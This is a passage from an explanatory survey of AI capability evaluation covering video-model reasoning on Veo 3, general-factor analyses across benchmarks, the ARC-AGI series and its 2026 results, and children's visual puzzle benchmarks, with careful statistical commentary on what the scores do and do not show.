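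Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5 by 5 grid when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Most of Veo 3's attempts may still have failed, because if all the mazes were equally hard, a 14% chance of success per attempt would be enough to solve 78% of them within ten. Veo 3 was also much better than Veo 2 at completing symmetrical patterns, though the wording of the instruction could change its success rate on a single attempt by 40 to 64 percentage points. It did worse than guessing on puzzles that required it to work out a rotation or a reflection from an example.

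Google's software uses a language model to rewrite each instruction given to Veo 3, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some of the tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes and symmetry puzzles from the picture alone. When they gave Gemini the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones and worse on larger ones. Specialised programs still did better than Veo 3 at older vision tasks, such as finding the edges of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that video models may become general-purpose systems for vision, which would still be narrower than general intelligence.

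In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far this kind of reasoning goes in Veo 3, using 12 types of problem. They generated six videos for each case and judged whether the videos showed a correct solution. Veo 3 could find a clearly visible object or follow a short path with few turns. It usually failed on long routes with many branches, and it lost track of small objects in cluttered scenes. When it folded flat patterns into solid shapes, the sides were often misaligned or passed through one another.

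Guo and colleagues judged video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but thought they could be useful alongside models built for reasoning. They examined a small number of chosen cases for each type of problem, so their results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes the models make than of how common those mistakes are. Both studies found that Veo 3 could solve short visual problems without training for them, and they differ mainly on how soon video models will solve longer ones. Google released Veo 2 and Veo 3 about half a year apart, so results from 2025 may be a poor guide to the video models of late 2026.

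## Whether scores on different tests rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between human test scores is about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). If AI systems follow the same pattern, a better score on a narrow test, such as a vision test, could be evidence of improvement in abilities that nobody had tested. The pattern also matters for scales that merge many benchmarks into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, because these scales make most sense if a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores.

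### How to measure a common dimension

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions that would explain the correlations among many tests. A simpler, related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across systems, called the first component. If all the weights have the same sign, researchers often call this component a general factor.

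Suppose there are n tests and every pair correlates at r. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance n. All the tests are alike, so each gets the same weight, 1/√n. In the variance of the weighted sum, each of the n tests contributes 1/n and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r/n:

variance of first component = 1 + (n − 1)r

share of total variance = [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

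With five tests that all correlate at 0.875, the first component explains 4.5/5, or 90%, of the variance. With five unrelated tests it explains 20%, because each of the five components explains an equal share. Small samples push the first component's share up further. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) shuffled the scores of seven models on five tests, which destroys any real correlation, and the first component still explained more than 58% of the variance in about one shuffle in 20.

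A general factor also differs from general intelligence. Test scores can have a very strong general factor even when every model does badly on every test, as long as some models are consistently worse than others.

### A strong factor in tests of language

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. But nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of exam questions, and the three on specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test. None of the 12 involved vision or spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence.

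The number of models can also overstate how many distinct models were tested. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and pointed out that many were modified versions or mixtures of a few base models. Ilić and Gignac had started with 3,862 entries and removed most of them for this reason. Hardy and colleagues found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores well. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks.

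Krakauer obtained the highest figure, 90%, from 19 models and five tests covering general knowledge, arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and science. When the models are split by release date, the first component explains 92% of the variation among seven released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers tuned models for programming and others for long chains of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the tests had become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, and when scores crowd towards the top, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. Groups of seven are also too small to measure the fall precisely.

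Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets them as trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming. But the subtraction should produce nearly the same average whether or not any abilities conflict. Because the component weights the five tests almost equally, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model with a positive leftover on one test must have a negative one on at least one other. If the leftovers vary equally on all five tests, their average correlation must be −0.25.

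Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether four benchmarks of professional work and tool use measure anything that a general score misses. The main sample was 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 of a leaderboard's benchmarks. The same model at two effort settings counted as two configurations. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Two tests of whether anything beyond that factor mattered gave opposite results.

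The structural test counts a further factor only if it explains more than would be expected from random data, and none did. For the predictive test, Zhu hid one of the four benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the best-fitting prediction method, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu's explanation is that the structural test is stricter. In a sample of 96, a second dimension must be large to stand out from chance, but a much smaller one can improve a prediction. A finding of "one factor" is therefore compatible with real differences between abilities that are too small for the structural test to detect.

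In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. They took the scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two results are not independent. Zhu left out the leaderboard's one benchmark with pictures because too few models had a score on it.

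Haznitrama and colleagues tested vision separately, with puzzles that require completing a three-by-three grid of shapes. Across the ten models they tested, scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

### Twelve tests of physical and spatial ability

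The best evidence about perception comes from *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026). The study compares 51 models on 12 benchmarks that developers use to evaluate AI for robots and other physical tasks. These were the ones with enough results to compare, out of an initial 152 models and 51 benchmarks. Of the 564 scores, 405 came from published reports and 159 from tests the researchers ran themselves. The models ranged from small ones with a billion weights to GPT-5.4.

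All 12 benchmarks use pictures or video, but they test different skills. In one, a model answers questions about a video tour of a space. In another, it marks a free spot in a picture where an object could go. Others involve combining several views of a scene, judging depth, counting objects, or working out what a robot could grasp. These tasks are much closer to carrying tea through a crowded kitchen than ImageNet was, although none tests whether a real robot succeeds.

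Navasardyan and Davtyan used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The correlation averaged 0.49 over all pairs of benchmarks and was never negative. The first component explained 55% of the variation, close to the 53% that the formula gives for 12 tests at that average correlation. CV-Bench, which turns older computer vision tasks such as counting and judging depth into questions, was the benchmark most closely related to the component, at 0.88.

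This common dimension could be spatial skill or general ability. To find out which, the researchers collected the same models' results on nine benchmarks not designed to test spatial ability and calculated a separate first component from them. Across the 32 models with enough data, the two components had a rank correlation of 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 0.97, so the models' order on the general tests predicted their order on the physical ones very well.

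However, six of the nine general benchmarks also use images or video, so the figure of 0.95 partly measures how scores on vision tests correlate with scores on other vision tests. The correlations with individual benchmarks are more informative.

| General benchmark | Input | Models | Rank correlation with the physical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, questions on many subjects | Images and text | 29 | 0.95 |
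| Video-MME, general video questions | Video and text | 26 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | Text | 16 | 0.87 |
| DocVQA, reading documents | Images and text | 22 | 0.75 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Text | 23 | 0.73 |
| LM-Arena, users' preferences | Text | 10 | 0.62 |

The three benchmarks that use only text are the best guide to whether perception scores predict other abilities. Their correlations are lower but still substantial, although the last is so uncertain that it could be zero.

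Some of the agreement may arise because models can answer some visual questions from the text alone. *DatBench* (2026), a study by the company DatologyAI, tested 27 small vision-language models on visual benchmarks with the pictures removed. On one popular benchmark, models could still answer more than 70% of the questions. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points on counting but by only 15 on spatial reasoning. One of the spatial benchmarks, RealWorldQA, is also among Navasardyan and Davtyan's 12. A model that is better at guessing from the wording would score higher on such a test even if it were no better at interpreting pictures.

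Navasardyan and Davtyan next removed the part of each physical score that general ability could predict. The average strength of the correlations fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6 out of 66. Krakauer's arithmetic problem does not arise here, because they estimated general ability from other tests. The correlation between a test of robot planning and one of relative positions fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so general ability accounted for most of that link. The correlation between two tests of pointing to places in a picture fell only from 0.86 to 0.80. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger drop, from 0.66 to 0.09, among 45 models that read documents.

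A higher pointing score can therefore reflect either a better model overall or more practice at pointing. Specialised training clearly affects scores. On four of the 12 benchmarks, which the researchers chose because they overlap little, a small Tencent model trained for physical tasks ranked sixth, just ahead of Google's far more versatile Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### Why correlation is not transfer

Two abilities can improve together even if neither helps the other. Suppose an app contains two networks, one for labelling pictures and one for solving mathematics problems, that share no weights or training data. If the company selling the app doubles its spending on both networks each year, both may improve.

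| Model | Spending on each network | Pictures | Mathematics | Pictures, relative to trend | Mathematics, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2023 | $1 million | 52 | 19 | +2 | −1 |
| B, 2024 | $2 million | 58 | 38 | −2 | +3 |
| C, 2025 | $4 million | 68 | 47 | −2 | −3 |
| D, 2026 | $8 million | 82 | 66 | +2 | +1 |

These invented scores correlate at 0.98, and the first component explains 99% of the variation. But each doubling adds about 10 points for pictures and 15 for mathematics. The last two columns show how far each score is from that trend, and their correlation is exactly zero.

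Now suppose the company spends more on the picture network alone and raises its score from 82 to 92. The mathematics score would stay at 66, because nobody had changed the mathematics network, but someone who relied on the correlation would expect it to rise to about 81.

Real models share weights between tasks, so some transfer is possible, but the common influences in the example also affect real models. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores to model size. In Zhu's sample, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The same adjustment lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%.

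A large factor therefore remains after researchers adjust for release date, but that doesn't prove transfer either. Models released in the same month can still differ in budget, data quality and the skill of their developers, all of which affect many abilities at once. Adjusting for date can also remove part of a real common ability, if newer models are better at everything because they learned something that helps with every task.

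Only controlled experiments can separate these possibilities. In the paired models that Wu and colleagues trained, making the models larger raised both language and spatial scores, while training on pictures barely affected general language ability. Language and spatial scores would therefore correlate strongly across those models, even though learning from pictures had not caused the correlation.

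### How the choice of models inflates the factor

All these studies selected models that could take most of the tests. Navasardyan and Davtyan required scores on at least eight of their 12 benchmarks, and Zhu's main sample included only configurations with scores on all 12. The 2012 ImageNet winner could not have qualified, because it could not read questions. Even the specialized robotics models in the physical audit were mostly adapted from general-purpose models such as Alibaba's Qwen, so they started with broad abilities.

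Adding narrow systems could change the result. If the four imaginary models are joined by a photograph labeller that scores 90 on pictures and 0 on mathematics, the correlation falls from 0.98 to −0.06. The drop is so large partly because the sample is so small, and one labeller among 51 models would matter much less. But engineers have built many narrow vision systems since 2012, and a sample that included them in proportion to their numbers would probably have a much weaker general factor, or none.

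A test of whether skill at perception brings other abilities with it should include systems that were never meant to do mathematics, and score them zero, because they are the clearest cases in which it did not. Leaving them out is reasonable when helping a customer choose between general-purpose models, since a zero would be unfair to them there. The selection does show that dozens of systems can now attempt all the tests, which is a real change since 2012.

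Correlations between tests also depend on the range of models compared. A sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones will have high correlations, because the largest are better at nearly everything. *DatBench* compared 26 vision-language models with between 1 and 10 billion weights, and some of the correlations disappeared. Scores on charts and general visual questions still correlated at 0.90, but mathematics and spatial reasoning correlated at −0.19. One model, R-4B, had the highest mathematics score and the lowest spatial score. With only 26 models, the true correlation between mathematics and spatial reasoning could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2, so this is weak evidence that the two skills conflict. It is better evidence that the strong positive correlation found in broader samples does not hold among models of similar size.

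## Whether models can handle tasks they were not trained for

A model can score well on a dozen benchmarks because its developers trained it on similar questions. To find out whether it can do something new, researchers need a test that nobody could have prepared it for. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which runs the test, holds yearly contests and has released two harder versions.

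### Coloured grids with a hidden rule

The original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and every puzzle has a different rule. The test taker then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid exactly.

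One of the easiest puzzles gives examples as pairs of grids, each with three rows and three columns. Every row of the first grid has one grey cell and two black ones. In one pair, the grey cell is on the right in the top row, in the centre in the middle row and on the left in the bottom row. The second grid has a green row, then a yellow one, then a red one. The colour could depend on the row's place in the grid or on the position of its grey cell. In another pair, all three grey cells are on the right and all three rows turn green, so the position of the grey cell must set the colour. If the new grid has grey cells on the right, on the left and in the centre, from top to bottom, the rows of the answer are green, red and yellow.

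Chollet had several reasons to think that memorised skill would not help with ARC puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three examples of its rule, compared with more than a thousand examples of each label in ImageNet. The rule never comes up again, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores secret, so a large table of old puzzles and their answers would have no matching entry. The puzzles require only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and no language or facts about the world.

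The pairs never completely determine the rule, so a solver also has to guess the way a person would. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes another researcher's program that applies a different rule to the grey-cell puzzle. The program accepts wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. This rule fits all the pairs, but few people would think of it. Marcus's number-copying networks made the same kind of wrong choice when they learned to end every number with a zero.

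### Six years of scores on the puzzles

Models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but uses rules that take several steps to apply. People need about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one of the originals.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
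| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 87.5% | |
| May 2025 | o3, as released | | 3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The cost per puzzle also fell, from about $4,500 for the early o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

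The best models now do better than most people on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. According to the same survey, an average online worker solved 77% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and an average participant in ARC Prize's study solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, by which it means that at least two people solved each puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win, and then use what it has learned on later levels that combine several rules. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

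The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each level earns

level score = (actions by a typical person / actions by the model)²

If a typical person needs 20 actions to finish a level and the model needs 40, the model scores 25%. If it needs 200, it scores 1%, so trying everything at random scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the last level counts as much as the first three together. A model can score slightly above 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the typical person, but its total can't exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for any length of time between them.

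ARC Prize measured how many actions people typically need by paying members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco. They played for 90 minutes and received roughly $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game, and about ten people played each one. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's number, but changed this because one lucky early choice could set the baseline. The change raised scores by only about half a point.

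People who got stuck on a level don't count towards the human baseline for that level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished the whole game in 145 attempts (42%). Two of 14 people finished the game bp35, while all ten who tried r11l finished it. A typical person would therefore score far below 100%, and a model that scores 100% has matched the people who succeeded at each level.

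### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The leading models did very badly at first. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. Scores then rose very fast.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
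|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Several of the autumn figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

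The two setups differ in what information carries over between turns. In the standard setup, every model gets the same short prompt, which explains that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model's reply is included in its input on the next turn, but the software discards its hidden reasoning. If a model works out what a lever does but doesn't write this in its reply, it must work it out again. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

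OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, the model completed all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required one setup for everyone, according to The Decoder. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published both scores.

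The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for advertising the higher score, which the model and its software achieved together. The adapted setup gave Astra no information about the games, though, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The higher score is a fairer measure of what the product can do, but the lower one is better for comparing companies.

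Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build software with particular games in mind after seeing three of the games. The best version raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but the model still scored 0% on the game bp35. ARC Prize therefore leaves such systems off its official leaderboard.

In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

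### What changed in the models

Larger networks and more training text raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 only from 0% to 5% in four years. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without a reasoning stage were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in March 2026.

The early o3 was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. Such a model writes out a possible rule, checks it against the pairs, and tries another if it fails. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark. The amount of reasoning varies enormously. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

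Program search makes the checking exact, because the solver writes each candidate rule as a short computer program and runs it on the pairs. For the grey-cell puzzle, a program that always colours the rows green, yellow and red from top to bottom would fail on the pair in which every row turns green. A program that uses the position of the grey cell would reproduce all the pairs, so the solver would run it on the new grid. The winner of a 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written operations in this way and solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Language models can write much better candidate programs and revise the ones that nearly work. In late 2025 the company Poetiq used this process to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, though the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

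The same approach works in the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program that predicts what each action will do, test those predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan their moves. Claude models scored about 99% on the public games this way, shortly before Astra came out.

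Astra did something similar without special software. It wrote notes on rules, positions and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it noted the lengths of several extending arms and the order in which to change them. When the researchers also let it run code, it built tools as it played. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with the screen.

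By then, long reasoning before every move mattered less. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapted setup and reasoning switched off. It did better on the standard setup with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because a model that can't reason privately reasons more in its reply, which the software keeps.

### Training aimed at the test

ARC tests how a model handles novelty only if the puzzles are new to the model. Chollet and colleagues found a sign that they were less new to Gemini 3 Deep Think than they seemed. Their software gives a model grids of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material.

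Developers could go much further by having a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its answers by computer and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. A secret puzzle would then be a new case of a very familiar task, much as a sketch of a teapot was for CLIP. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much it raised the scores.

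Small specialised networks show how much practice on a test's format can raise scores. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, about a ninth as many as the 2012 ImageNet winner, and can only solve grid puzzles. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights, scored 20%. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. A narrow system can therefore do quite well on a test of general intelligence, so a high score is good evidence of generality only when the system was not built for the test.

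The same caution applies to the 2026 contest, whose entrants had to run their systems offline on modest hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, based on an open model from Alibaba, that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Its agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files while they play. Frieder credits the result to many separate design choices, all made by an engineer who knew what the test was.

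ARC Prize took more care with ARC-AGI-3, publishing only 25 of the 135 games and giving the private ones different rules. To check that two games were different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. A laboratory could still build thousands of its own puzzle games and train on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), which neither confirms nor excludes such training. If OpenAI did train Astra this way, its success would be weaker evidence that models can handle entirely new tasks, although learning to explore unknown games in general would still be a much broader skill than labelling photographs.

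Skill on one ARC test has not reliably predicted skill on the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Better memory tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score, which was still far below the ARC-AGI-2 score. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests have the same designers and assume the same basic knowledge, so these gaps are a reason not to infer broad ability from a high score, even on a test made to measure it.

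### Whether a model can reuse the rule

A person who has understood the grey-cell rule can do more than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five other uses of a rule on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

- write a program that applies the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- make up a new pair
- repair a pair that contains an error
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

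The five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 completed the fewest grids but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%.

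Some of the drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Most of the failures thus came from ordinary unreliability, and varying the tests added about five percentage points.

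Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. That figure adds little, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The models also took each test in a new session without their earlier work, so they had to infer the rule again every time. The study is good evidence that the models of spring 2026 inferred rules unreliably, but weaker evidence that they couldn't reuse a rule once they had it. Nobody has given people the same five tests for comparison. The study tested all five models before Astra, most of them on low reasoning settings.

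### Closed games and an open world

The games leave out much of what makes unfamiliar situations hard. The same action in the same state always has the same result, there is always a way to win, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. The traveller in a strange city has none of these guarantees. The games also require almost no perception. The designers wanted to test reasoning instead of sight, so a model receives the exact colour number of every cell. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no evidence that a model can make sense of a cluttered kitchen, and progress in labelling photographs contributes little to that success.

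ARC Prize accepted these limits when it published Astra's scores. It called the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence. Gary Marcus largely agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the system impressive and felt vindicated that it had built symbolic models of the games. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

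Models have repeatedly improved faster than Chollet expected. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. In February, in a post quoted in replies to a forum comment by intenex, he predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it. Astra mastered it a little over five months after the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize had also expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. By December ARC Prize cited AI proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, as evidence that models could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated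 them formally.

In December 2024, Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks still existed in March 2026, but they are lasting less and less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test the ability to invent new ideas, which many ordinary people may not find easy.

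## Where broadly capable models still fail at seeing and acting

The ARC-AGI-3 games hardly test visual perception. In January 2026, two research groups reported that leading models often failed at visual puzzles most children can solve, such as following a tangled line to its end. These failures suggest that a model can be broadly capable, and even prove theorems, without having good perception.

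### Children's puzzles

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles of 22 kinds, guided by children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one puzzle, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver has to match each item to its bin. Others involve counting the blocks in a stack or choosing the piece that fills a gap. The puzzles require very little reading or knowledge.

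Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models, with 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a line to its end | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
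| Work out how folded paper will look | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Recognise a structure from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four puzzles, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison with particular ages is rough, though the gap between models and adults is much better established.

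In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on ten other tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. The tasks included reading clocks, assembling jigsaws, finding the numbers from 1 to 16 in a scrambled grid, and counting body parts on animals that sometimes had an extra one. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3%, compared with 67.3% for GPT-5 and 40.1% for GPT-4o. Three children are too few to show what is typical for that age. GPT-5 scored 82% on visual memory tasks but only 48% on tracking tasks, which were also a weak point on BabyVision.

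The best data on children come from *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which used results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. In two of its six tasks, a child picks the picture that matches a word or a sentence. The other four involve school mathematics, completing a pattern, working out what characters in a story believe or feel, and telling a rotated shape from its mirror image.

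Models did well on words, sentences and mathematics, and poorly on patterns. Every model did about as well as guessing on the rotated shapes. Neither changing the instructions nor fine-tuning for spatial reasoning reliably helped. Within mathematics, children had trouble with fractions and multiplication, while models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. However, Tan and colleagues limited even the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning, and shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels. Their results may understate what the same models could do in ordinary use.

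### Whether larger models saw better

On BabyVision, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 14.6% with 4 billion weights and 22.2% with 235 billion, a gain of less than eight points from nearly sixty times as many weights. The versions with 8 billion and 32 billion weights scored 13.1% and 17.4%.

Larger size helped models, but much less reliably with tracing and rotating than with words and sums. On LEVANTE-bench, larger models were more accurate on most tasks, though not at rotating shapes. On KidVis, two families of models gained 2 and 6 points when their size increased roughly tenfold, but Qwen3-VL's score fell from 38.6% with 8 billion weights to 36.3% with 30 billion. Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox", but a difference of two points on 500 questions could easily be chance, and the 30-billion version uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token.

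### What changed during 2026

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, lists BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for the company's own Kimi K3. The gap between the best model and the adults had shrunk from 44 points in January to less than 4.

The test conditions had also changed, because in July the models could write and run Python programs, which they could not do in Chen and colleagues' tests. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. Moonshot AI tested models with and without Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images. With five attempts per question, Claude Fable 5 solved 23% without Python and 46% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% without it and 35% with it. Access to Python may therefore account for much of the improvement on BabyVision.

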